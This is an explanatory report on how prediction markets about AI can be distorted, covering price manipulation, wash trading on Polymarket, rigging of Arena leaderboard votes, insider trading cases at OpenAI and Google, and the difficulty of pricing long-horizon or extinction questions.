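Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make a market more accurate. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarises their argument. Manipulators trade for reasons other than information, so on average they lose money to better-informed traders. Those losses make it more profitable to study the question, which attracts more informed traders. In the logarithmic example above, someone who knows that 20% is right can push the price back down from 50% and expect to earn the 19.3 units that the manipulator expects to lose. Laboratory experiments support part of the argument, since traders expected biased orders, discounted them and kept prices accurate.

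The argument fails when correcting the price isn't worth anyone's time, which is probably what happened on Manifold. In a pool of 100 Yes and 100 No contracts, pushing the price from 50% to 55% costs 10.6 mana and gives other traders an expected profit of 0.5 mana, which was worth half a cent. Even at the researchers' 200-mana limit, the reward would have been about ten cents, too little to make researching a question worthwhile for a player who didn't care a lot about the leaderboard.

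Traders may not correct a manipulated probability even on a busy market. If outsiders can't find out what an AI company is planning, a larger reward for correcting the probability won't produce better information. Informed traders may mistake the manipulator's bets for inside knowledge, lack the money to bet against them, or not want to wait years to be paid. If the manipulator can change how the question resolves, the people betting against the manipulation will lose.

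In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated a market to study how much money a manipulator would need. They added one rich trader, who always overestimated the probability by ten points, to a market of 100 well-informed traders. The rich trader needed about 40% of all the money in the market to distort the price meaningfully. The well-informed traders earned more when the rich trader was present, as expected from Hanson and Oprea's argument.

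That 40% threshold may make manipulation look harder than it is. According to the researchers' approximation, the error in the price equals the rich trader's share of the money multiplied by the error in that trader's valuation. A trader with 40% of the money and a ten-point error therefore moves the price by about four points. But a manipulator can choose a much larger error. Someone with only 10% of the money who bet as if an event with a 20% chance were certain would move the price by about eight points.

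Mild herding, in which traders partly follow the price, hardly slowed the simulated market's recovery. When everyone followed the price completely, errors lasted longer and the price became unstable. Traders who were slow to change their minds also delayed the correction. The simulated traders received fresh evidence about the truth in every round, which gave them a big advantage over people who forecast AI.

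On some AI contracts, even 40% of the money traded is a small sum. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, lists a contract on whether a model called Muse Spark would top the Arena ranking on 23 May 2026. It drew 21 traders and $274 of trading, 40% of which is about $110.

### Fake trading on Polymarket

Wash trading means buying and selling without taking on any real risk, usually between accounts that the same person controls. Suppose someone trades 1,000 contracts between their own two accounts 50 times at 62 cents each. The site records $31,000 of trading, which costs the trader nothing if there are no fees. The price stays at 62%, and the trades add no information about the event.

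In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in Polymarket's public records. They scored each account on how often it closed its positions, then repeatedly adjusted that score using the scores of the accounts it traded with. The adjustment helps distinguish wash traders, who trade almost entirely with each other, from honest trading programs, which may also open and close positions quickly but trade with all sorts of people.

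The researchers classified nearly 25% of Polymarket's trading up to October 2025 as probable wash trading, and 14% of its 1.26 million accounts as probable wash traders. The weekly share of wash trading peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% by early October. Sport had the highest overall share, at 45%, compared with 3% for cryptocurrency and 17% for elections, although the estimated share for election markets reached 95% in one week of March 2025.

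All these figures are estimates, because nobody has a confirmed list of wash trades to check them against. Fortune (2024) reported an earlier analysis by the blockchain firm Chaos Labs, which estimated that wash trading made up about a third of the volume in that year's presidential market. The two studies used different methods and covered different sets of markets, but both found a lot of wash trading. Sirolly and colleagues' data end before American traders returned to Polymarket, so the current share could be quite different. They do not highlight a separate figure for AI markets.

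Most of these traders probably weren't trying to mislead anyone about the odds. Sirolly and colleagues suggest that many hoped Polymarket would reward active users with a new cryptocurrency, as other companies have done. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time and didn't check identities, so it was cheap and easy to look active. Groups of wash traders typically lost money overall, because outsiders sometimes interfered with their trades.

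Fake trading still misleads readers who take volume as a sign of how many people support a price. One of the researchers, Yash Kanoria, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market". Fake trading can also draw attention to a market, since Polymarket's home page ranked markets by trading volume over the previous 24 hours. Counting accounts instead of dollars can still mislead readers, because some of the suspicious groups contained tens of thousands of accounts.

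Even genuine trading volume is an imperfect guide to accuracy, as the 2024 election markets showed, although recent trading did help prices recover in the Manifold experiment. The amount of money people are offering to trade close to the current price is a better measure of how easily someone can move it. Readers can see those offers on an exchange, but a manipulator can post offers and withdraw them before anyone accepts.

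### Tampering with the source

According to DeFi Rate, Kalshi and Polymarket will each settle their December 2026 contracts on the best AI model by checking Arena's ranking once, on the 31st. A false lead in that ranking would only need to last until then.

Arena visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied how someone could rig these votes in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. The simplest method is to work out which answers come from the favoured model and always vote for them. But a typical model appeared in only about 1% of contests, so gaining one place in the ranking would take more than 10,000 votes, and more than 20,000 near the top.

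A more efficient method is to identify both models in every contest and cast whichever vote helps the favoured model most. Arena calculates all its scores together, so a vote between two other models can still affect the favoured one, most obviously when the vote goes against the model ranked just above it. With this method, Min and colleagues could improve a model's ranking with only hundreds of votes. They added the false votes to a copy of 1.7 million old votes rather than to the live site, and they had warned Arena in September 2024.

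The threat to the contracts is less certain than this result suggests. Many of the test models were well below the top of the ranking, while the contracts usually concern first place. Arena also looks for unusual voting patterns, and it may have improved its defences since the study.

New models are probably the easiest to attack, because they have few votes. Suppose a rival has won half of its contests against models with the same score. 300 rigged losses would lower its score by about five points if it has 20,000 votes, but by about 32 points if it has only 3,000. The larger drop is more than the gap between the top four American labs in the spring of 2026. An attacker also needn't wait long for a leading lab's models to appear. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) recorded daily appearance rates of up to 34% for models from OpenAI or Google.

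Some contracts depend on a new model's exact score. According to Struct, Polymarket traders bet $189,000 on whether the next Claude Mythos model would start with at least 1,540 points on Arena, and $117,000 on whether it would reach 1,520. A few points can decide such a contract without changing the ranking.

AI companies can also raise their scores without casting false votes. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. In the researchers' simulation, choosing the best of ten versions added about 100 points, enough for voters to prefer the model 64% of the time over an otherwise equal one. The ranked version might not be the one customers could use.

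Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking, but they disclosed this and had a good case. The researchers recommended that Arena publish every score and limit private testing to about three versions at a time. Selective testing makes the price a weaker guide to which company has the best model, although the contract still resolves correctly because it pays on the published ranking. If all the leading labs test selectively, the advantage may largely cancel out among them, and smaller developers will lose the most.

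No published report seems to show that anyone has determined the outcome of an AI market by rigging Arena. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't see who cast Arena's votes. People can also influence the final ruling on a market, as the dispute over UMA's minerals vote showed, but that requires a different kind of attack.

The best-measured case of tampering with a source comes from cryptocurrency. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin rose over a five-minute window. A holder could therefore profit by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the window closed. Dai and colleagues found that net orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds. When the contract was close to even, about a quarter of the resulting price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the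 orders weren't based on news.

The researchers then examined the 10% of windows with the most unusual late orders, about 1,600 in all. When these orders went against a side that had a 90% to 100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

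Those numbers alone don't prove manipulation, because large late orders would overturn some results whatever their purpose, and the researchers identified the suspected manipulators by their profits. A rule change in August provides stronger evidence. Polymarket began using the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds counted for only a sixth as much, and the suspicious pattern largely disappeared. The researchers' test found 921 suspect accounts in the 79 days before the change, which had made $7.4 million. Over the next 79 days, the same accounts made $8,000.

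Averaging would probably help less with Arena than with Bitcoin, because a push to Bitcoin's price fades within seconds, while a false vote keeps affecting a model's score until somebody removes it. Using the average ranking over the last two weeks of December would still force attackers to start earlier and give Arena more time to catch them. US law requires contracts on regulated exchanges to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". It's unclear whether a contract that depends on one reading of a public vote meets that standard.

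### Why would anyone pay to move a price?

A manipulator who loses $160 on a bet may still benefit if a newspaper quotes the price. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that a well-known price can change what people do by showing them what others seem to believe. For example, donors who privately doubt that a candidate can win may each keep giving because the others do. Once they all see the same low price, they may stop together, which makes the candidate more likely to lose.

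Nechepurenko's main political example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. Polymarket's price for a withdrawal rose from about 19% before the June debate to roughly 50% the next day. The price could plausibly have influenced politics, but donors and journalists had also watched the debate, so nobody can say how much difference the price made, if any. Nechepurenko acknowledges this and considers the evidence stronger in finance, where traders respond within hours to the market's implied chance of an interest-rate cut.

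Prices may attract the most attention when they are easiest to move. Nechepurenko estimates that Polymarket's presidential market had the most public influence between June and August 2024, when an order of a given size moved the price more than ten times as far as it did close to the election. The estimate of influence relies on rough measures of media attention. Still, the problem is probably common, because journalists want a number when a story breaks and many traders arrive later.

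Waiting a few hours can filter out some weak signals. After the debate, the price of a Trump win jumped by 11 points, but only two of those points remained four hours later. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, the price rose by about the same amount and stayed there. Nechepurenko proposes a credibility index that gives a price movement a higher score if it lasts, most trades go in the same direction, and many traders take part.

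A patient manipulator could score well on this index. Steady buying in a quiet market pushes the price in one direction, and splitting the purchases among many accounts makes the movement look broad. The movement might also last, since much of the price change in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment remained two months later. Comparing the price with an independent forecast is probably a better check than waiting to see whether the movement lasts.

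An AI company looking for investors would benefit from seeming likely to take the lead, and campaigners might want a higher displayed probability of an AI disaster. Nobody seems to have documented either kind of manipulation. The easiest targets would be questions that have few forecasters and appear on only one platform, because they take little effort to move and readers have no other forecast to compare them with.

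## Does trading on inside information help or harm AI markets?

Inside information can make a contract on an AI launch more accurate in its last few days. But readers gain little from this, and the losses it causes other traders can reduce trading and make the price less reliable. It is unclear how often insiders trade on these markets. The public evidence consists of one confirmed dismissal at OpenAI, federal charges over a Google engineer's bets on search rankings, and many trades that merely look suspicious.

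AI markets are unusually exposed to insider trading because a few companies decide when models come out, and many of their employees know the date before the public does. The law firm Littler says people now bet on things such as the launch date of a technology company's app, and warns that a vast number of employees may have access to such information. The sums can be large enough to tempt them. According to Struct, 448 traders traded $497,000 on one contract about whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 on 17 November 2025.

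*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases on Polymarket involved contracts with a deadline, which is the usual form for markets on launches. However, most of the best-known cases concern military operations rather than AI.

### The cases at OpenAI and Google

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets, including Polymarket. According to the report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, this was the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such trades. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the bets, so outsiders can't tell how much the employee made or whether the bets concerned a model launch.

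Unusual Whales, a financial data company, had found other suspicious bets in Polymarket's public records. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (blockchain accounts; one person can own several) around OpenAI events since March 2023. Some concerned the release dates of GPT-5 and of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made more than $16,000, and the wallet was never used to bet again. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history were used to stake a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

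The sums in another suspected case were much smaller. In December 2025, four accounts together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th, The Information reported. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. The newsletter The Deep View doubted that anyone at OpenAI would risk such a valuable job for a few thousand dollars. That doubt is fair for most employees, but at least one did take a similar risk, and a friend or business partner who hears the date has less to lose.

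The Google case is better documented, though its details are still allegations. In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he used Google's internal data to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million.

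Those bets were on Google's Year in Search, an annual list of popular searches, not on AI. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (Edelstein, 2026), about three quarters of the money went on three bets against leading candidates for the most-searched person: $937,688 against Bianca Censori, $613,587 against Pope Leo XIV and $509,149 against Donald Trump. On 27 November, prosecutors say, Spagnuolo checked the data again, saw that the singer d4vd had taken the lead, and bet on d4vd at odds barely above zero.

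Gizmodo reported that the same Polymarket account, AlphaRaccoon, had made over $150,000 by picking the launch day of Gemini 3.0. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention that bet. If the prosecutors are right about who owned the account, a Google engineer profited from a Google AI launch, but this alone doesn't show that he knew the date in advance.

Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) reports that Spagnuolo entered no plea at his first hearing and that the court released him on a $2.25 million bond. Google put him on leave. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, but did not outright deny that he had used Google's information. No ruling seems to have become public by early December.

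### Why a flag isn't proof

Unusual Whales looks at an account's age, trading history and bet sizes, among other things. A new wallet that makes one large, correct bet just before an announcement looks suspicious by all three measures. Researchers have applied more formal tests to far more accounts. Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and identified 1,950 as possible users of non-public information. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) sorted 12,355 wallets that had bet on long shots and classed 556 as potential insiders.

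A search for suspicious winners will also find people who were just lucky. If 1,000 people open new wallets and each bets on one of ten equally likely launch days, about 100 will win. If those winners never bet again, each will look much like the wallet that bet on Altman's return. Judging the 13 browser wallets would require knowing how many new wallets bet on other dates and lost.

A cluster is harder to explain by luck, but it needn't consist of insiders. Traders copy one another. In *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026), Allyn describes Discord users telling each other to check AlphaRaccoon's account before betting on the search rankings. The 13 wallets could have belonged to 13 employees, to one employee, to one employee and 12 people who copied the first bet, or to outsiders who had seen a rumour.

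Ruling out rumours requires knowing when the news first became public, which is often hard to establish. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) covers 18 markets on the 2026 conflict between the US and Iran, but only one met all the requirements for measuring leaks. An AI launch has a clear announcement time, but hints may have circulated online for weeks beforehand.

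Prosecutors in the Google case had evidence that isn't on any blockchain. According to the complaint, AlphaRaccoon placed its first search bets the day after Spagnuolo opened the confidential data. Money from a linked wallet also went to a payment account he had opened with his Italian identity card. Nobody has published evidence like this for the 60 wallets that bet on OpenAI.

### Do insiders make the price more accurate?

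Advocates of prediction markets have often welcomed insiders. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praised the site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. This argument is sound for readers who want only an accurate forecast and don't care who supplied the information. If employees' bets raise a launch contract from 40% to 90% and the launch happens, the Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.01.

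However, insiders make the most money by buying before the price moves, so they have a reason to trade quietly. The alleged Google bets show how little a reader may learn from such trading. Gizmodo reports a nearly 20-fold gain on d4vd, which implies an average price of about 5 cents. The Defiant described the market as "utterly wrong" about the search rankings, even though someone who apparently knew the answer was betting on it. The much larger bets against the favourites probably did more to correct prices.

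Even a complete correction may come too late to matter. The browser bets came at most 40 hours before the launch. That much notice could help a trader but would rarely change what a journalist or official did. Insiders also know more about launch dates than about the questions that matter most to policymakers, such as when AI will outperform most professionals.

Most of the accuracy of market prices probably comes from skilled outsiders rather than insiders. Gómez-Cram and colleagues credited about 3% of accounts, or about 54,000, with most of the movement towards correct prices. Even if all 1,950 possible insiders were among them, they would make up less than 4% of the group, though a few well-informed accounts could matter more than their number suggests.

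### What insiders cost other traders

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a model launches by Friday, and public evidence makes this 50% likely. An ordinary trader offers to buy Yes contracts at 49 cents and to sell them at 51. When the other person knows no more than the public does, the trader earns an average of 1 cent per contract. When the other person knows the answer, the trader either sells a contract for 51 cents that will pay $1 or buys a worthless one for 49 cents, and loses 49 cents both ways. If insiders place a share s of the orders, the trader's expected profit per contract, in cents, is

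(1 − s) × 1 − s × 49.

The trader's average profit falls to zero when s is 2%, meaning that one order in 50 comes from an insider. If insiders place 10% of orders, the trader loses an average of 4 cents per contract, or $40 on a thousand contracts.

The trader can break even only by offering worse prices. In this example, the gap between the buying and selling prices has to be 100 × s cents, so with 10% insiders the trader must buy at 45 cents and sell at 55. Somebody who estimates the chance at 54% from their own research has no reason to buy, so the price doesn't reflect what they know. Other people leave because trading costs too much, which makes insiders a larger share of those who remain.

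| Insiders' orders | Other orders | Insiders' share | Trader buys Yes at | Trader sells Yes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0% | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 45 cents | 55 cents |
| 10 | 45 | 18% | 41 cents | 59 cents |
| 10 | 20 | 33% | 33 cents | 67 cents |

A website that displays the midpoint would show 50% in all four cases, even as the market became too expensive for most people to use.

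Insider trading clearly hasn't driven people away from prediction markets in general. Monthly trading rose from $1.2 billion to over $20 billion in about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*. Mitts and Ofir, cited in *ForesightFlow* (2026), estimate suspicious profits on Polymarket at about $143 million over two years, which is small compared with those volumes. But much of the total trading is on sport, and the damage is probably concentrated in markets where a few people know the answer in advance. Nobody seems to have measured how much insider trading has reduced activity in AI launch contracts.

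Some insiders can also change the outcome. A manager who holds 20,000 No contracts on a launch by 31 March, bought at 40 cents each, would make $12,000 if the launch slipped to 1 April. Or the manager could buy Yes contracts and rush out a model that wasn't ready. No such case at an AI company has become public, but Kalshi has suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races.

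Bets can also reveal secrets. In *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective describes trading bots that look for signs of insider bets and alert their users. In a later report, the organisation warns that foreign militaries could watch for the same signs. An AI company could also spot insider bets on a rival's release date and bring forward its own launch. Someone could mislead the bots by imitating an insider, opening a dozen new wallets and betting on the wrong date.

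### Bans, identity checks and prosecutions

OpenAI bars employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that the gun maker Smith & Wesson goes further and forbids any bet connected to the company. This broader ban is easier to enforce because the employer doesn't have to show what the employee knew. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) surveyed more than 100 companies, banks and other businesses in March and found that many had no explicit rule. Google says Spagnuolo's alleged bets broke its policies, but also that he found the search data with a tool available to every employee, so limiting access would probably have helped more than another policy.

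Kalshi bans insider trading and knows its customers' names. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes how Kalshi's staff compare those names with employment records, social media and lists of campaign workers. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and said it had passed that number in the first three months of 2026. These checks are less likely to catch an employee who passes a launch date to a friend. They also often come too late to help other traders. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reports that in October, Kalshi was examining a few small bets that had correctly predicted the next White House press secretary.

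Polymarket's main defence is its public ledger, which lets anyone search for suspicious trades. Its chief legal officer, Olivia Chalos, told NPR that the site is "transparent, traceable" and that its cooperation had led to charges. But the ledger identifies traders only by wallet, and it helps people copy the trades of suspected insiders.

US regulators will soon know more about who is trading. Tupikova reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) that the CFTC approved a new reporting rule in November 2026, which will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. The rule will probably have less effect on Polymarket's international site, which isn't a CFTC-registered exchange and is where the alleged Google bets took place.

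The CFTC brought its first insider-trading case over event contracts in April 2026, against Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier. Prosecutors allege that he used classified information to make about $410,000 on Polymarket by betting on the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He has pleaded not guilty. DLA Piper's *DOJ and CFTC bring insider trading charges involving event contracts* (2026) notes that the CFTC relied partly on a ban on misusing government information. That ban wouldn't cover an AI company's launch date, so the Google case better shows what could happen to an AI company's employee.

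Much depends on whether these contracts are "swaps", a type of financial contract that the CFTC regulates. Spagnuolo's lawyers say his bets were ordinary gambling. They argue that if bets on Google searches were swaps, a charity raffle would be one too, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). In November, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that the sports contracts of another company, Novig, weren't swaps (Tupikova, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*, 2026). That ruling helps the defence but doesn't bind the judge in Spagnuolo's case. The same question is unresolved in Van Dyke's case and will come up at his trial, which is due to start soon (Tupikova, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, 2026).

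Spagnuolo's lawyers also argue that US law doesn't reach a foreigner betting on a foreign platform. To overcome this objection to the commodities charge, prosecutors must show a "direct and significant" link to US commerce. Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin (2026), in *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, think the harm to Google may be the prosecutors' best argument. They expect prosecutors to have much more difficulty when both the trader and the employer are outside the US. That would include an employee of a Chinese AI company who bet on its next model from outside the US.

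Congress was threatening a crackdown by May 2026, according to ABC News. The Trump administration wants the CFTC, not the states, to police the industry. Until the courts or Congress settle what the law covers, a US employee who trades on inside information is usually at greater risk of being fired than convicted, because firing is easier.

### What can insiders gain without a cash market?

Insiders can gain much less on platforms that don't pay cash, but they can still reveal what they know.

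| Platform | What an insider could gain | Effect on the published number |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Mana and a higher place on the leaderboard | Potentially large, since most markets have few traders |
| Metaculus | Medals, a better record and a larger share of some cash prizes | Small when many people have forecast |
| LEAP | No betting returns | Small, and published later |

Suppose an employee who knows the date of a launch gives it a 99% chance on Metaculus, while everyone else gives it 50%. If the launch happens, the employee earns a Peer score of about 68, which is a big gain on one question but a modest one in a long tournament. On a question with 100 forecasters, the newest forecast carries only about 5% of the weight, so the median would hardly move. Other forecasters might win less prize money, but nobody has staked anything.

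A bet on Manifold could reveal more inside information. An employee who would never risk $10,000 on Polymarket might bet mana on a launch for fun, and that bet could visibly move the price. Confidentiality agreements presumably still apply, but a rule against "personal gain" is harder to apply to mana, which has no cash value. Inside information can also reach Manifold and Metaculus without any employee using them, because their forecasters can look up Polymarket's price.

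## Can platforms handle questions that settle decades from now, or never?

Platforms can do reasonably well on questions that settle a few years from now if they pay interest on traders' stakes. They can't give people a selfish reason to forecast human extinction honestly, because nobody would be left to collect a reward. Researchers have proposed scoring forecasters against one another on questions about extinction and the likely effects of policies. This method has worked in one short-term experiment, but it can reward people for repeating the consensus.

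### Money tied up for years

Suppose a market asks whether an impossible event will happen within five years, and Yes trades at 15%. A No contract costs 85 cents and is certain to pay $1, but 85 cents in a savings account at 4% interest would grow to $1.03 in that time, so nobody has a reason to correct the price. Buying No earns more than saving only if Yes trades above about 18%, because 82 cents in the account would grow to $1.

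The same problem affects events that might really happen. If an event has a true chance q and the market settles in T years, buying No beats the savings account only when Yes costs more than

1 − (1 − q)/1.04^T,

and buying Yes beats it only when Yes costs less than q/1.04^T. Ignoring fees and risk, any price between those limits can persist.

| True chance | Settles in 1 year | Settles in 5 years | Settles in 10 years |
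|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 4% | 0% to 18% | 0% to 32% |
| 5% | 5% to 9% | 4% to 22% | 3% to 36% |
| 50% | 48% to 52% | 41% to 59% | 34% to 66% |

In 2025, traders staked $3.3 million on a Polymarket contract about whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Betting against it paid 5.5% a year, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). The post *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* suggests that some people bought Yes because they expected No holders to want cash for other bets later in the year and to sell at a loss, which would push up the price of Yes. With nine months left, Yes cost about 3 cents, and a commenter on the post calculated that No paid slightly less than a Treasury bill. Similarly, a 3% price on a distant AI catastrophe might not mean that traders think it has a 3% chance of happening.

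It's unclear how much locked-up money distorts prices in practice. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a 2013 study of 1,787 markets on the betting exchange Intrade. The study found that in markets with more than 100 days left, prices of 20% were too high and prices of 80% too low, by 4.7 to 10.9 points.

Maresca's own estimate, 0.72 points, is much smaller. It comes from 400 simulated markets, each with ten copies of GPT-5.2 as traders. Each trader had $10,000 and saw 200 random draws to help it estimate the event's true chance, which was either 5% or 95%. The markets settled after either four days or two years. Traders could also put money into a safe investment that returned 4% a year or a riskier one with an expected return of 10%.

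| Simulated market | Average error in the final price | Share of traders' wealth in contracts | Gap between bid and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% | 1.3 cents |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% | 2.7 cents |
| Two years, 4% interest | 2.1 points | 62% | 2.3 cents |

Interest removed about 83% of the extra error. Maresca thinks the effect of interest on participation may matter more, because markets with little money in them are easier to manipulate.

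The simulation probably understates the problem for AI questions. Its sample of 200 draws reveals the true chance to within a percentage point or two, so few traders had a reason to push the price far from it. People betting on whether AGI will arrive by 2031 may disagree by tens of percentage points, and enthusiasts could distort the price without anyone being willing to tie up money to correct it. Maresca also left out cautious traders, because they rarely bet in trial runs.

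Maresca suggests that the Intrade figures overstate the problem, since distant events are more uncertain. But uncertain traders can still be well calibrated, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why events priced at 80% happened more than 80% of the time.

### What the platforms offer

Kalshi began paying interest in October 2024, initially at 4.05%, and told customers in *Great deal. Bad graphic design* that they no longer had to choose between earning interest and making a trade. Polymarket followed in September 2025. Few long-dated markets have both opened and settled since then, so there is little real-world evidence on whether interest improves prices.

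| Platform | What it offers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 3.5% a year on cash and open positions | US customers with an average balance of at least $250 |
| Polymarket | 4% a year on open positions | 13 listed events in March 2026, all political |
| Manifold | Interest-free loans, each day worth 1% to 3% of a user's positions | Capped overall and for each market; the market needs more than ten traders |
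| Metaculus | Points and medals, with no stake to lock up | Medals come only at the end of a period that can last ten years or more |

Kalshi's interest scheme is the most useful for AI questions because it isn't restricted to selected markets. Without interest, a trader who could earn 4% in a savings account does better by betting against an impossible event five years away only if the market prices it above 18%. Kalshi's interest lowers that threshold to about 3%. The threshold is higher for someone who would otherwise buy stocks. Polymarket's *What are we doing?* says the company pays interest to "keep long-term pricing accurate", but none of the 13 eligible events concerned AI.

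Manifold tried paying 5% interest in January 2026 and soon stopped. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) explains that users had created fake markets to collect the payments. Kalshi doesn't have this problem, because customers can't open their own markets there.

Manifold lets users borrow back part of their stakes and bet it elsewhere. But it limits total free loans to the value of a user's positions minus existing loans, and loans on any one market to 5% of that amount. Users who reach the overall limit have a reason to prefer markets that settle soon. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that interest would work better, because traders always pay for a bet before borrowing the money back, and never get all of it.

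Metaculus forecasters don't tie up any money, so they lose nothing by giving an impossible event 0.1%. But they get no prompt reward for careful work. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the site groups questions into periods of one, two, five or ten years, or longer, and ranks forecasters when the period ends.

The delay is justified because early results can be misleading. Suppose ten five-year questions each have a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and will otherwise resolve No after five years. Someone who forecasts 99% on all ten will probably look very accurate next week, with about five correct forecasts and none wrong, and will look bad only when the remaining questions resolve No.

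The wait also means there is little evidence on how accurate such forecasts are. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on the site with forecasts made at least five years before the question resolved.

### Questions that leave nobody to collect

In 2017, the Metaculus user jzima asked, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* By October 2025, about 1,800 people had answered, and their combined forecast was 1%.

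In a real-money market on human extinction, a Yes contract would be worth nothing to anyone who planned to keep it, because it would pay nothing if people survived and nobody could collect if they didn't. Someone convinced that humanity was doomed would do better to spend the money now. They might buy Yes hoping to resell it to a more worried trader, but then they would be betting on how worried other traders become.

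A No contract would be almost as unattractive. At 4% interest, $1 in January 2100 is worth about 6 cents today, so even someone certain of survival would buy No only if Yes cost more than about 94 cents. Almost any price could therefore persist. If the platform paid interest, people would buy No, but they would push the price of Yes towards zero whether the true risk was 0.01% or 20%.

Points have the same flaw. Metaculus limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. The table gives the scores for a forecaster who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction, on Metaculus' scale, where 100 is perfect.

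| Forecast | Score if humanity survives | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85 | −232 | 53 |
| 0.1% | 99.9 | −897 | 0.2 |

The honest forecast has a much better expected score, but forecasters can only see their score if they survive, and in that case a forecast of 0.1% scores better. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a Metaculus commenter who, half joking, recommended forecasting the lowest possible probability for this reason.

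Most people probably don't care enough about points in 2100 to lie for them, and many presumably answer honestly because the subject matters to them. But without a working incentive, the 1% is closer to a survey answer than to a market price or a scored forecast, and survey answers about rare events can depend heavily on how the question is worded.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) describes an extreme case of the answer format affecting a forecast. In 2023, the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

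A median can also hide strong disagreement. By January 2025, 44 people had answered Metaculus' question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. If both figures give everyone equal weight, the higher half of the forecasts averaged at least 37%.

Some Manifold users have tried to design questions that pay out if people survive. One, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct*, asks what chance people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. The creator plans to poll experts in 2100. The price was 38%, with 17 traders. Another, *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign to*, uses a similar method and had three traders.

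These designs give traders a reason to think about the risk instead of always betting on survival. But experts in 2100 may decide that the danger was small because they lived through it. One commenter also pointed out that the creator may be dead by then.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

The Manifold markets use intersubjective resolution, which scores a forecast against a group of other people's answers when no outcome can be observed, but their traders still have to wait until 2100. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a faster version. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Those who come closest win the most, and the organisers can pay them as soon as everyone has answered.

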